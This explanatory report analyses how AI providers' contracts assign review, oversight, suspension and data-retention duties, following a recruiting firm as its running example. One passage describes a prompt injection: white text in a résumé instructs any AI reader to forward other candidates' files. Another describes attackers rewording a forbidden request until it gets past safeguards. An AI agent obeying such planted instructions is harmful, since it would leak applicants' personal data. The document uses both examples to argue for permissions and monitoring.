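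OpenAI's *Service terms* cover health and finance mainly by disclaiming responsibility. OpenAI does not intend its services for diagnosis or treatment, although it sells ChatGPT for Healthcare. Clinicians who use that product must verify its information and may not rely primarily on its output when making decisions about a patient. They also may not use it to analyse medical images or heart traces. The finance clause describes the output as informational and leaves the customer responsible for any decision. These clauses give few instructions on how to check the output.

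OpenAI's general usage policy goes somewhat further, banning tailored advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* likens this to Anthropic's August 2025 revision. But "involvement" is a weaker requirement than review before delivery, because a lawyer who helped design a legal chatbot has arguably been involved in its advice without reading any of it.

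### Duties for agents

Human review becomes harder when the product is an agent, an AI system that pursues a task through a series of its own actions, such as sending email, browsing websites or buying things. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all hold the customer responsible for the agent's conduct. Under OpenAI's terms, the customer decides what access and authority to give an agent and must provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences, which includes setting limits and reviewing the agent's actions and messages. Anthropic makes customers responsible for ensuring that their agents comply with its usage policy, including when the agents act through browsers and connected systems. Cornelißen concludes that a customer can't excuse a breach by claiming that the agent acted on its own initiative.

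Microsoft also requires customers to design their systems so that people can monitor decisions, detect anomalies and intervene, especially before sensitive or irreversible actions. Customers must document the system's capabilities and limits.

OpenAI has also reworded its rule on human review, apparently with agents in mind. In November 2025 it prohibited automating "high-stakes decisions" without review. By June 2026 it had changed this to "high-stakes actions", which include transactions and submissions as well as decisions. An agent that files someone's benefits claim doesn't decide whether they are eligible, but an error in the form could cost them the money.

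Suppose the recruiting firm gives an agent access to its applicant database and an email account. One applicant uses white text to hide an instruction in a résumé for any AI reading it to forward the other candidates' files. This technique is called prompt injection. If the agent follows the instruction, the firm is responsible under the contract, even though neither it nor the model developer intended this. Reviewing messages after the agent sends them would be too late, and approving each one beforehand would lose much of the time saved. The firm would do better to deny the agent permission to send files outside the company, which works like the independent speed limit on the robot arm.

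### Approval before use

The recruiting firm can start selling its tool without showing Anthropic how the review will work. Providers were stricter a few years ago. Microsoft registered customers of the Azure OpenAI Service and limited them to the uses they had described when they applied. OpenAI required developers to register their applications until 9 November 2022, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, when it switched to automated and manual monitoring.

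Advance approval delays honest customers and depends on what applicants choose to disclose, and a product can change soon after it is approved. Vetting every customer would also be expensive for a provider with many of them. But registration required customers to describe their use before they started, which gave the provider a description to compare with their later behaviour. AWS preserves part of this benefit by requiring customers to provide information about their intended uses and their compliance, but only when it asks.

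Providers still vet customers who want restricted capabilities. If Anthropic's real-time safeguards block legitimate work by a company that tests its clients' networks for weaknesses, the company can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to have them adjusted. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for customers in that field, and each program has its own eligibility criteria. Microsoft approves some customers for modified content filtering or abuse monitoring, and without that approval a customer may not use its AI services to identify people by face or voice. Microsoft also still requires registration for a category it calls limited access services.

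Customers have a strong reason to cooperate with these verification programmes, because they can't use the capability until they qualify. By contrast, customers need no approval to rank job applicants, and the model will rank them whether or not anyone reviews the result. Verification also has a narrower purpose than the review duty, because it helps the provider decide whom to trust with a capability but doesn't show how the customer behaves afterwards.

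A provider can also design a duty so that performing it creates evidence of compliance. When a customer's application lets members of the public create a synthetic copy of their own voice, Microsoft requires each person to record a statement supplied by Microsoft. The statement serves as a technical control because Microsoft can compare the voice in it with the recordings used to build the copy. A recruiting tool could similarly log whether the reviewer opened each file and how often reviewers changed a ranking, though Anthropic's policy doesn't require such a log. If reviewers changed only one ranking in a thousand, they were probably approving the list without reading it.

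### Whether customers are the right people to hold responsible

Anthropic's *I'm planning to launch a product using Claude*, a help page for businesses, calls safety "a shared responsibility". Anthropic acknowledges that its safety features are not failsafe and describes committed partners as a second line of defence. It recommends that these partners have a qualified professional review content that bears on sensitive decisions.

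Customers do know things the developer can't. The recruiting firm knows which employers use its tool, what the jobs require, and whether a low rank leads to a second look or an automatic rejection. The model receives only a résumé and some instructions, which might look the same in a training exercise for new recruiters as in a real hiring round. The firm also chose this use and profits from it. If the developer had to guarantee that every ranking was sound, it would probably forbid hiring tools or insist on inspecting each customer's business.

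The firm can't alter the model. Suppose the model marks down applicants with career gaps, many of whom have been ill or raised children. A recruiter who reviews one ranking at a time sees a plausible reason in each case and never sees the pattern. People also tend to defer to automated advice, especially when short of time. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Anthropic's rule could have this effect, because it makes the reviewer responsible for the accuracy of the result.

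The firm is better placed than the recruiter to discover the pattern. It could submit pairs of résumés that are identical except for the gap and compare their ranks. It could then rewrite its instructions to the model or switch to another model. Only the developer can retrain the model, and doing so once would help every employer that uses it. The firm would have to repeat the test whenever the developer replaced the model with a new version.

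The contracts do little to require the developer to make such a repair. OpenAI's 2023 business terms made the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating whether the output was accurate and appropriate for its use. Anthropic expects commercial customers to hold it accountable when its safety features fail, and provides an email address for reporting biased or harmful outputs. But it does not commit in its usage policy to answering such a report or correcting the fault.

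This objection is weak against the duties to review rankings and inform applicants, because only the firm and the employers can do either. It is much stronger against Microsoft's general duty to test for undesirable behaviour and mitigate it, at least when the model itself causes the behaviour. A better division of duties would leave review and disclosure with customers but require the developer to test common high-risk uses, including hiring, and publish the errors it finds. A firm that pays $60,000 a year for access can't afford to do much of that testing itself.

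## How duties pass through cloud hosts, resellers and open-weight licences

A customer that buys Claude directly from Anthropic deals with one provider, but many businesses reach it through a cloud host, which puts another company between the developer and the people whose conduct the rules cover. Each company in the chain can pass a duty on, weaken it or leave it out. A flow-down clause requires a company to impose the same terms on the next one in the chain.

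### From Anthropic to the employer

Suppose the recruiting firm runs Claude on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many developers. AWS hosts the model and sends the invoice, but AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Claude as "sold by Anthropic" and includes a version of Anthropic's commercial terms for these sales. The firm therefore has contracts with both AWS and Anthropic. It may not notice the contract with Anthropic, because under AWS's service terms (AWS, 2026) a customer agrees to a third-party model's terms just by using the model.

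The employers have a contract only with the recruiting firm, so Anthropic's rules on ranking candidates can reach them only through the firm.

| Duty | In Anthropic's terms | In AWS's terms | How it reaches the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of rankings | By a qualified person who can change the result | "Appropriate human oversight" | If the firm puts it in its contract or product |
| Telling applicants about the AI | Required | No such duty | If the firm puts it in its contract or product |
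| Warning users that output may be false | The firm must notify its users | No duty to warn, only advice to evaluate output | Through the firm's notice |
| Cutting off a user who breaks the rules | Anthropic may suspend the firm | The firm must do it immediately | Through the firm's control of accounts |

The duty to tell applicants is the easiest to miss, because a firm that read only its AWS documents would never learn of it. If the employer hires a staffing agency to do the screening, the duty has to pass through one more contract.

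In the Bedrock terms that AWS publishes, Anthropic allows the customer "and its Users" to use Claude only in compliance with Anthropic's usage policy. AWS also makes the firm responsible for end users' compliance with AWS's own terms. Neither clause requires the firm to add anything to its contracts with employers, so the firm can choose how to ensure that users comply. Cohere, which also sells models on Bedrock, sets more specific duties. Its customers must report a user's breach immediately and follow Cohere's instructions, which may include cutting off the user's access.

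If the method is left to the firm, the employer may never see the rules it is supposed to follow, because the firm has little reason to advertise rules that make its product slower to use. A true flow-down would put the duties in the employer's contract, where the employer's lawyers would read them. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* do something similar for Claude for Work, its product for offices, by requiring a business that buys it to tell its users that the usage policy applies to them. The same document doesn't require this of businesses that build their own products on Claude.

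Even a flow-down wouldn't normally give Anthropic a claim against the employer, because Anthropic isn't a party to that contract. The firm and the employer could give it one by naming Anthropic as a third-party beneficiary, an outsider who can enforce the clause. AWS does this for Microsoft in the terms for Lightsail, a hosting product that can include Microsoft software. Its Bedrock terms don't do this for model developers, perhaps because most developers have their own contracts with the customer.

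AWS and Anthropic both restrict resale, which stops the chain from growing without their knowledge. Anthropic lets customers use Claude to power products for their own clients, so the firm may build it into a recruiting tool, but it needs Anthropic's approval to sell employers a plain login. It is less clear whether the firm needs approval if the tool has a chat window where recruiters can ask about anything. Anthropic does authorise some resellers and applies its usage policy to their customers, but those customers have to agree to the policy somewhere, and they may not be bound by it if the reseller leaves it out of its own contract.

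### A vendor that passes the terms on by link

Hyland, which makes document-management software, passes on Bedrock's terms in one sentence. Under Hyland's *Third Party* (2026), models provided through Bedrock are "subject to" the AWS service terms and any applicable third-party model terms, with a link to each. ConductAtlas counts 1,033 sentences in the AWS service terms of September 2026, some on subjects far from AI, such as emergency telephone calls and tax exemptions.

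The links formally preserve every duty. A hospital that uses Hyland's software can follow them to AWS's responsible AI policy and, if the model is Claude, to Anthropic's usage policy. But Hyland's sentence doesn't name the model, so the hospital would have to find out elsewhere whose rules apply. AWS also wrote its terms for its own customers, so the hospital can't be sure whether "you" means Hyland, the hospital or both.

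The linked text changes often. AWS published versions of its service terms dated 11 May, 1 June, 9 June, 20 August and 1 September 2026, and a link takes Hyland's customers to the latest version without any action by Hyland. This keeps the vendor's contract up to date, but the hospital's duties can change without either party having read the new terms.

The recruiting firm could copy Hyland's method in an afternoon. In a dispute with an employer, it could then show that the employer had accepted the rules. Applicants would gain more from a plain clause in the employer's contract, such as "You must tell each applicant that AI helped to rank them."

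### Obeying two companies at once

AWS and Anthropic each have rules for conflicts among their own documents. Anthropic's commercial terms contain no ranking clause, but its service-specific terms override them for the services they cover. Neither company ranks its documents against the other's, so the firm has to obey both sets, which usually means following the stricter rule.

Anthropic lets Claude control equipment that could injure someone, such as a robot arm, provided a person can stop the equipment and an independent controller enforces its limits. AWS states that its AI services, which include Bedrock, "are not intended for use in" hazardous environments or critical systems that could cause serious injury, and it makes the customer responsible for any resulting liability. A robot arm that meets Anthropic's requirements may therefore still fall outside the uses AWS intends.

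The two contracts also reinforce each other. Anthropic requires customers who buy through a marketplace to comply with the host's policies, so a customer who breaks AWS's rules also breaches its contract with Anthropic. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* warns customers that AWS may suspend their access to a model, or to Bedrock as a whole, if they don't comply with applicable terms. AWS runs automated checks for violations of the model developers' terms as well as its own.

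Anthropic has the contractual right to suspend the firm, but it can see little of what the firm does. According to its service-specific terms, the technology it supplies for Bedrock gives it no access to a customer's prompts and outputs, with an exception for its most capable models. AWS is therefore better placed to notice a breach of Anthropic's rules, but it gains little from enforcing a duty that isn't in its own policy.

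### Who keeps and reads the traffic

Until June 2026, AWS kept Bedrock customers' prompts and outputs away from model developers. The exception for the most capable models began that month, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 and required all traffic to them to be retained for 30 days on every cloud platform. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which covers the models subject to this rule, says, "These policies follow the model." Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that a single request may not reveal an attack. For example, an attacker might reword the same forbidden question hundreds of times until one version gets past the safeguards.

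At first, retention on Bedrock also involved sharing data with Anthropic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) describes a setting called "provider_data_share" that customers had to turn on. It sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where staff could review them. AWS needed customers' consent because its customer agreement promises not to disclose their content to third parties except where the law requires it. According to ConductAtlas, AWS added a clause on 9 June stating that customers who opted in were instructing it to transfer their content to Anthropic.

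Customers objected immediately. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted by InfoQ, argued that Bedrock's entire value was its neutral position between companies and model developers. One customer with health data asked whether Anthropic would sign the privacy agreement that US law requires before a company can share patient records. European customers had to consider whether US authorities could demand the retained data. Companies could block the setting across all their accounts, but AWS gave security teams no advance notice and didn't announce the control. On 12 June, three days after the launch, AWS reported that Anthropic had asked it to revoke everyone's access to both models because of a US export control directive.

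The sharing requirement has since ended. AWS removed the consent clause on 1 September, according to ConductAtlas. The next day, Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic was backing away from mandatory retention for enterprises after they objected. In *Data retention*, AWS now calls "provider_data_share" a legacy setting and states that it does not share customers' content with model developers.

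Most customers still can't use these models without retention. To call Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2, the recruiting firm must allow AWS to keep its traffic for up to 30 days and AWS staff to review it if necessary, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. The résumés stay inside AWS. If the firm has chosen zero retention, AWS blocks its requests. The firm could instead use Claude Opus 4.8, for which AWS keeps nothing. For OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock, AWS retains only the traffic that its classifiers flag.

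Anthropic's contract gives it broader rights than it currently uses on Bedrock. Under Anthropic's service-specific terms, customers who use these models, including through a cloud host, still agree that it may retain and review their data. If AWS and Anthropic resumed sharing data, Anthropic would already have the customer's permission, and the main contractual obstacle would be AWS's promise not to disclose content. A customer therefore has to read both contracts and AWS's technical documentation to learn who can see its data.

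Google's arrangement resembles AWS's current one. Google Cloud classes all versions of Claude Fable and Mythos, along with several of OpenAI's GPT models, as "Advanced AI" and applies a separate safety addendum to them. Authorised Google employees may assess flagged prompts and ask the customer to explain them. Google Cloud warns that customers who don't address the problem may lose access to its AI platform or its other cloud services. Anthropic says retained data stays in Google's cloud.

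Anthropic's documents are less clear about Microsoft's arrangement. On Microsoft Foundry, the retention setting applies to a whole Azure subscription, so a customer with zero retention has to open a separate subscription for these models. Anthropic says that Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI are managed by their hosts and that Anthropic normally has no access to customers' data on them. It doesn't name Foundry among these platforms or say that data retained on Foundry stays with Microsoft.

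Customers therefore can't reliably tell who holds their data from the host's name. AWS also offers Claude Platform on AWS, for which AWS handles billing but Anthropic processes the content outside AWS. If the recruiting firm confused this product with Bedrock, it could send applicants' résumés to a company that its privacy notice doesn't mention.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a planned system that would let eligible larger customers store the retained traffic in their own cloud accounts. Automated monitoring would look for serious misuse and send warnings to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee would have to review the content. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can have zero retention, available on Bedrock until 31 December 2026.

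This design suits a bank that worries about stolen passwords, because its staff can investigate without showing confidential records to an outsider. It works less well when the customer is misusing the model, since the warning goes to the offender. Large customers can influence the rules. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including all the US banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Three months of pressure from such customers changed a condition that AWS had presented to everyone else as fixed.

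### When the licence is the only link

AWS, rather than the developer, sells some of the models on Bedrock. These include Alibaba's Qwen models, for which AWS links to Alibaba's licence terms. These models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, and run them without the developer's servers. If the recruiting firm uses Qwen on Bedrock, it must also follow AWS's responsible AI policy, which covers third-party models that AWS provides. If it downloads Qwen to its own computers, only the licence applies, and neither AWS nor Alibaba has an account to suspend or traffic to inspect.

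Some developers therefore write rules about use into the licence. The best known of these behavioural-use licences are the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. BigScience, an international research project, released its language model BLOOM under one in 2022, and the image model Stable Diffusion came out with a similar licence that year. Users may run, change and share the model, except for purposes the licence forbids. BLOOM's forbidden purposes include medical advice and fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights.

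RAIL licences also require anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, to make the restrictions an enforceable part of their own agreement with the recipient. BLOOM's licence counts providing access through an API as passing the model on, so a company that hosts BLOOM this way must bind its customers to the restrictions too.

Meta's licence for Llama 4 is less demanding. It incorporates an acceptable use policy, but a company that distributes the model or a product containing it doesn't have to write the policy's restrictions into its own contract. The company must supply a copy of the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". Meta's policy would also protect job applicants less than Anthropic's. It bans unlawful or harmful discrimination in employment and requires customers to tell end users about known dangers, but it doesn't require anyone to review a ranking or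 tell an applicant about the AI.

Both kinds of licence depend on each person in the chain passing the terms on. Suppose a programmer trains Llama further on old résumés and uploads the result anonymously without Meta's licence. The recruiting firm downloads it and never sees Meta's terms. Meta could easily find the firm but has no contract with it, because its contract is with the programmer, whom it can't find.

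### Whether anyone owns the weights

Copyright could fill this gap because it binds even people who have not agreed to anything. Copying a protected work requires permission, and if the only permission available is a licence with conditions, ignoring those conditions can be infringement. Open-source software relies on this principle, but it is doubtful that an AI model's weights are a protected work at all.

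US copyright protects original expression by a human author. A large model's weights may not qualify, because a training algorithm sets these billions of numbers by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the model's errors on its training data, and no person chooses any of the values. Developers can reply that their staff chose the data and designed the training, and that copyright protects compiled software even though a machine produces the final code.

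The comparison with software is weak because a compiler translates a program that people wrote, and no human text corresponds to the weights. Designing a training process looks more like devising a method, which copyright doesn't protect. The cost of training doesn't justify copyright either, since the US Supreme Court held in 1991 that effort alone isn't enough. In the United States, the case against protection therefore seems stronger, though the courts haven't settled the question. The European Union separately protects databases that took substantial investment, but a database consists of items that mean something individually, and a single weight doesn't.

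Even if copyright protected the weights, it might not help enforce the restrictions that matter most. In 2010 a US appeals court considered software that played World of Warcraft automatically, in breach of the game's licence. It held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the breach involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution, and that the ban on automatic play was an ordinary contractual promise. A ban on discriminating against job applicants would probably be one too, because the harm lies in how an employer uses the ranking. Copyright is more likely to cover the duty to pass on the licence, since that duty concerns distribution.

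Without copyright, a developer would also lose some of its remedies. A copyright owner who wins in court can often get an order to stop the infringement, and US courts can sometimes award damages without proof of loss. The winner of a contract claim usually recovers its losses from the breach. Meta loses almost nothing when a recruiting firm treats applicants unfairly, and the applicants who bear the loss aren't parties to the licence.

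A copyright claim can have some effect without a court ruling. After the first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, Meta sent a takedown notice to the software platform GitHub, which removed a tool for downloading the weights. A platform has good reason to comply with such a notice without deciding whether the claim is sound. But takedown notices work only for copies hosted by a company that cooperates. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Meta said the use was unauthorised and violated its policy, but it had no way to cut off their access.

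### Models without restrictions

Many leading developers of open-weight models no longer try to control how people use their models. They release them under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, standard software licences that allow use for any purpose and mainly require users to preserve the legal notices.

| Model | Licence | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Meta's own | Acceptable use policy |
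| Gemma 3 (Google) | Google's own | Prohibited use policy, with a flow-down |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | Apache 2.0 | None |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0 and a short usage policy | Users must obey the law |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Apache 2.0 | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | MIT | None |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | MIT | None |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | Modified MIT | None, but very large products must display the model's name |

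Some developers on this list used to have stricter licences. DeepSeek attached a list of forbidden uses to its V3 model in December 2024, then released R1 under the MIT licence a month later. Google's Gemma 3, from 2025, had a flow-down much like RAIL's, which Google dropped in Gemma 4 in April 2026. Developers probably switched partly because corporate lawyers already know the standard licences and can approve them quickly. A licence that forbids certain uses also fails the usual definition of open source, which doesn't allow discrimination against any field of activity.

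Critics of behavioural restrictions argue that people who intend harm will ignore them, so only honest users bear the burden. That is persuasive for a fraudster, who is already breaking the law, but less so for the recruiting firm, which wants to avoid disputes and whose larger clients may ask to see its licences. A clause that nobody could enforce in court might still lead such a company's lawyer to insist on human review. A developer that adopts the MIT licence gives up that influence too.

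Anyone who downloads an unrestricted model can use it without agreeing to any rules. Someone who steals a Bedrock password hasn't agreed to any either, but the account holder is responsible for how the account is used, and AWS can close it. Nobody can cut off a copy on a private computer in this way. Running the model on a server rented from AWS restores a little control, because AWS's general acceptable use policy applies to everything its customers run. However, AWS's responsible AI policy covers only the AI services and models that AWS provides, so it appears not to cover a model that a customer brings to a rented server.

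The recruiting firm can therefore remove most of its contractual duties by changing models. Ranking résumés doesn't require the most capable system, and a downloaded copy of Qwen could probably do it. Employment and privacy law would still apply, but no provider's contract would require the firm to have a person review rejected candidates or to tell them about the AI. If a competitor made this switch and sold a faster, cheaper tool, firms that stayed with Claude would be at a disadvantage for following Anthropic's rules, and the competitor's applicants would get none of the protection those rules provide.

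## Notice, suspension and the power to change the terms

If the recruiting firm stays with a hosted model instead of a downloaded one, the provider decides how long the firm has to correct a breach, adapt to a new rule or replace a model that is about to be retired. Some of these periods last for months, but in an emergency the firm may get no warning.

### Time limits in the contracts

If a customer breaches the contract, the provider must usually give notice and allow time to fix the breach, called a cure period, before terminating. Different rules apply to suspension, which is a temporary withdrawal of access, and to changes to the contract or the service.

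| Event | OpenAI | Anthropic | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination for a material breach | 30 days to cure | 30 days to cure | 30 days to cure | 30 days to cure |
| Suspension | Notice first, unless urgent | Reasonable efforts to give notice | Immediate, on notice | 24 hours to correct a policy violation, none if urgent |
| Change to the main contract | 30 days if OpenAI judges it material, otherwise on posting | 30 days after posting | On posting, with some exceptions | 30 days if material |
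| Loss of a major function | Notice, with no minimum period | 60 days before retiring a model | 12 months, with exceptions | 12 months, with exceptions |

The AWS and Google Cloud entries describe the companies' general cloud agreements as of 2025. Both companies sold storage and computing long before they sold language models, which may explain the 12 months' notice. AWS can skip this notice if giving it would be too burdensome.

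The OpenAI entries come from the company's May 2025 agreement. The version in force since January 2026 has the same rule on lost functionality (quoted by ConductAtlas) and a similar list of grounds for suspension.

If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI emails the customer's account address. The customer then has only five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' notice if it does. If the email arrives on a Monday and the engineer who reads that mailbox is away until Tuesday of the following week, the customer has lost the right to leave under this rule.

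Customers may also leave if OpenAI materially weakens its security measures, but the five days for doing so start from the update itself, so a customer could lose the right before learning of the update. In the version for US federal buyers, the five days start when the customer becomes aware of the update.

Leaving can also be expensive. Suppose the firm has committed to spend $60,000 over a year, pays monthly, and leaves after three months because an update has spoiled its rankings. Under the 2025 agreement, any unpaid minimum commitment becomes due on termination unless the customer terminates "for cause". OpenAI doesn't define that phrase, so the firm might owe $45,000 for a service it no longer uses.

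Acceptable use policies can change on a different schedule. Anthropic published its current policy on 8 October 2026 and put it into effect 35 days later, compared with 31 days the year before. Anthropic promises to email customers when it updates the policy, but the policy itself sets no minimum notice period.

For the recruiting firm, 35 days may not be enough. It could add a notice to the application form within a week, but the duties to review rankings and inform applicants depend partly on the employers, and the firm might have 40 employers on one-year contracts. An employer halfway through its contract doesn't have to accept new terms, so the firm could breach Anthropic's policy on the first day even if it tried to comply.

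Microsoft gives customers more time in a comparable case. It promises to defend them against copyright claims over the output of its Azure OpenAI Service if they install certain safeguards. When it introduces a new safeguard for an existing service, customers have six months to add it. A shorter period would make the promise hard to rely on. Six months would also give the recruiting firm a realistic chance to change its contracts, although applicants would have to wait longer for the protection.

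### When a model is retired

A provider may withdraw a model while the contract continues. Old models take up hardware that newer ones could use, and they may have weaker safeguards. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Once the model is retired, requests to it fail. In 2025 Microsoft promised the same minimum for generally available models on Azure OpenAI, but only 30 days for previews, while AWS promised six months on Bedrock. In April 2025 OpenAI gave customers three months' notice that it would withdraw a preview of GPT-4.5 from its API.

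Sixty days is plenty of time to change the model's name in the firm's software, but checking whether the replacement ranks people the same way takes longer. The firm would have to resubmit its test pairs of résumés, identical except for a career gap, and might find that the new model penalizes the gap more heavily. If the provider retires the old model halfway through a hiring round, the firm must either rank the remaining applicants with a different model or rank everyone again.

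Short notice is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Microsoft and AWS both require customers to test what they build, and a firm with two months to replace a model may test less thoroughly than one with six.

### Suspension without warning

The cure period applies only to termination, so it protects customers less than it seems to. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI may suspend a customer if the law requires it, if the customer violates the agreement or a policy, or if suspension is necessary to stop a "Security Emergency". OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to give notice first, but it may suspend without notice to the extent reasonably necessary.

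There are good safety reasons for this power. Suppose someone steals the recruiting firm's access key and uses it to search other companies' networks for weaknesses. At one request per second, the thief could send about 2.6 million requests in 30 days. A warning might also reach the thief, who could work faster or move to another account. Cure periods suit breaches that a customer can undo, such as an unpaid bill, but the firm could not undo a break-in.

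The provider also has to act before it knows much. A thief with a valid key looks like a customer whose behaviour has changed, and it may take days to tell them apart. Suspension is useful here because the provider can reverse it. Anthropic only has to suspect that a customer may have violated its usage policy before it can act.

A suspension can seriously harm the customer. Once the recruiting firm loses access, employers who may have done nothing wrong can't rank applicants, and recruiters have to read every résumé themselves or postpone their decisions. The firm might owe the employers refunds but have no claim against Anthropic, which accepts no liability for a customer's losses from a suspension, according to ConductAtlas' *Service Suspension Without Liability*. OpenAI also reserves the right to suspend or terminate a customer's credit balance, so prepaid credits are at risk too. Losing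 the model for a day is a nuisance in recruitment but could be dangerous in a hospital that uses it to sort urgent messages.

Two provisions in OpenAI's 2025 agreement limit the effects of suspension on customers. If the problem lies with one end user, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that person's account, and may do so itself if the customer doesn't act promptly. OpenAI must also make reasonable efforts to restore a suspended customer's access after verifying that the customer has resolved the problem, but the agreement sets no deadline for verification. OpenAI separately promises to tailor suspensions narrowly, but that promise refers only to Security Emergencies, which the agreement defines broadly enough to include any use that could reasonably result in liability to OpenAI.

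By 2025, OpenAI had made it easier to suspend a customer for violating its policies but harder to terminate the contract. Its older business terms allowed suspension only for "repeated or material violations", and OpenAI first had to make reasonable efforts to let the customer resolve the issue. It could also terminate the contract on the same grounds. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI can suspend a customer for any violation without first offering a chance to resolve it, but termination requires a material breach that remains uncured after 30 days. This seems a reasonable exchange if most suspensions are brief.

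Anthropic can suspend customers for reasons unrelated to misuse. The grounds listed in ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Suspension Right* include a material increase in the cost of providing the service and the loss of a vendor Anthropic depends on. Anthropic can also end the contract with 30 days' notice when there has been no breach, according to ConductAtlas' *Termination for Convenience with Asymmetric Notice*. A customer can therefore lose access despite complying with every rule, as users of Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock did when the export control directive arrived in June 2026.

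The argument for immediate suspension is strong when someone has stolen a key or is building a weapon, but weak when a recruiting firm has forgotten to tell applicants about the AI. A warning with a deadline would probably correct the omission without shutting down the product, though applicants rejected in the meantime would bear some of the harm. Google Cloud's 24-hour rule comes closest to reflecting this difference, because it reserves immediate suspension for cases such as a threat to its network or suspected unauthorised access. The rule gives a customer enough time to change a faulty setting, but not to renegotiate 40 contracts.

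Anthropic has moved slightly in the same direction. The enforcement clause in its previous policy listed throttling, suspension and termination, and the November 2026 version adds warnings and limits, according to ConductAtlas. But Anthropic doesn't commit to trying the milder measures first.

### What customers have to report

Providers could enforce their rules more easily if customers told them when something went wrong. The contracts require some reports, mostly about security. OpenAI requires customers to notify it promptly of unauthorised access to their account or its services. Its *App Developer Terms* (2025) also require developers who connect their own software to those services to report vulnerabilities and breaches promptly.

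OpenAI places extra duties on customers that use its API in the separate environment it runs under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. These customers must monitor their applications for abuse and, if they detect "notable spikes on high severity abuse", notify OpenAI and discuss the problem in good faith. This duty covers misuse by the customer's own users, which the customer may notice before OpenAI does. Cohere similarly requires customers to report a user's breach immediately.

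None of these duties clearly applies when a lawful product harms someone by mistake. If the recruiting firm discovers that for six months its tool has ranked every applicant with a career gap too low, neither OpenAI's 2025 agreement nor Anthropic's usage policy requires it to tell the developer. Anthropic invites reports of inaccurate, biased or harmful output but doesn't require them. The omission matters because the same fault may affect other firms that use the model, and only the developer can connect their reports.

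A mandatory report would also give the firm a reason to keep quiet, because describing the fault might reveal that nobody had reviewed the rankings. The provider could then suspend the firm using the firm's own report. A reporting duty would therefore work better if the provider promised not to suspend customers who report promptly and correct the problem, unless there is immediate danger. The requirement to discuss abuse "in good faith" is a step toward this, but it doesn't protect the customer from suspension.

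### Rules that one party can rewrite

The provider can also change what counts as a breach. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI may update the contract or its policies by posting a new version on its website. It gives at least 30 days' notice if it decides "in its sole judgment" that the change materially affects the customer's rights or obligations, unless the law requires a faster change. Customers accept the update by continuing to use the service.

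A customer that objects to an update may stop using the service or terminate under the agreement's termination clause, but that clause applies only if the other side has committed an uncured material breach, become insolvent or ceased business. A permitted update meets none of these conditions, so on a literal reading the recruiting firm could stop sending requests but would still have to pay its minimum commitment. Courts don't always uphold changes made by one party, but a firm with a $60,000 contract is unlikely to spend another $60,000 on a lawsuit to challenge one.

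Customers who sign an order form with OpenAI have some protection against later changes to its terms, but those who buy through its website don't. Updates to the agreement and policies generally don't apply to an order form that both sides have already signed, unless the law requires the change or the customer starts using a new service.

OpenAI's main agreement has been fairly stable. ConductAtlas (2026) records a shortened page header in May 2026 but no change to the customer's obligations. The service terms change more often. ConductAtlas lists revisions on 2 June, 13 June and 11 September 2026, and OpenAI updated the terms again on 13 November. The service terms outrank the main agreement, so a customer who reads only the main agreement may miss a change that overrides it. The June and September revisions mostly added terms for new offerings, such as financial services, and probably changed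 little for a firm that ranks résumés.

Providers can amend their terms to remove protections as easily as to add them. Anthropic's review duty apparently lapsed for recruiting tools in 2025 and returned in November 2026. Anthropic attributes its yearly updates to changes in its models' capabilities and to customer feedback. Job applicants are not customers, so they have no obvious part in this process.

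### The platformisation paradigm

*Private Ordering and Generative AI* (2024), by Lilian Edwards, Igor Szpotakowski, Gabriele Cifrodelli and colleagues, examined this kind of power in the industry's early contracts. The researchers collected terms and conditions between January and March 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release. Their sample included large and small providers from several countries, with models that produced text, images and other output, as well as some businesses that built on those models. They mapped many kinds of clauses, including content restrictions and dispute resolution, but their published analysis concentrates on copyright and data protection.

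Edwards and colleagues found what they call a "platformisation paradigm", in which providers of generative AI present themselves as neutral intermediaries, like search engines or social networks. A social network can plausibly argue that its users should answer for the posts they write, so its terms typically make users responsible for content while reserving broad powers to remove it. AI providers adopted the same arrangement even though their own models produce the content. They also escaped many of the duties that legislatures were beginning to impose on social networks.

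OpenAI's 2025 agreement still fits this description in some respects. It assigns the output to the customer, makes the customer solely responsible for using and evaluating the output, and lets OpenAI decide when a change to the rules is material. The recruiting firm therefore answers for a ranking that OpenAI's model produced, under rules that OpenAI can revise.

But the paradigm fits today's business contracts less well than it fits the terms that Edwards and colleagues collected. Their study was a pilot and predates most of the agreements discussed here. Several providers have since promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over output, which a company that saw itself purely as an intermediary would have little reason to do. Business customers also shape the output more than someone who types a question into a chatbot, so it is fair for them to share responsibility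 for it.
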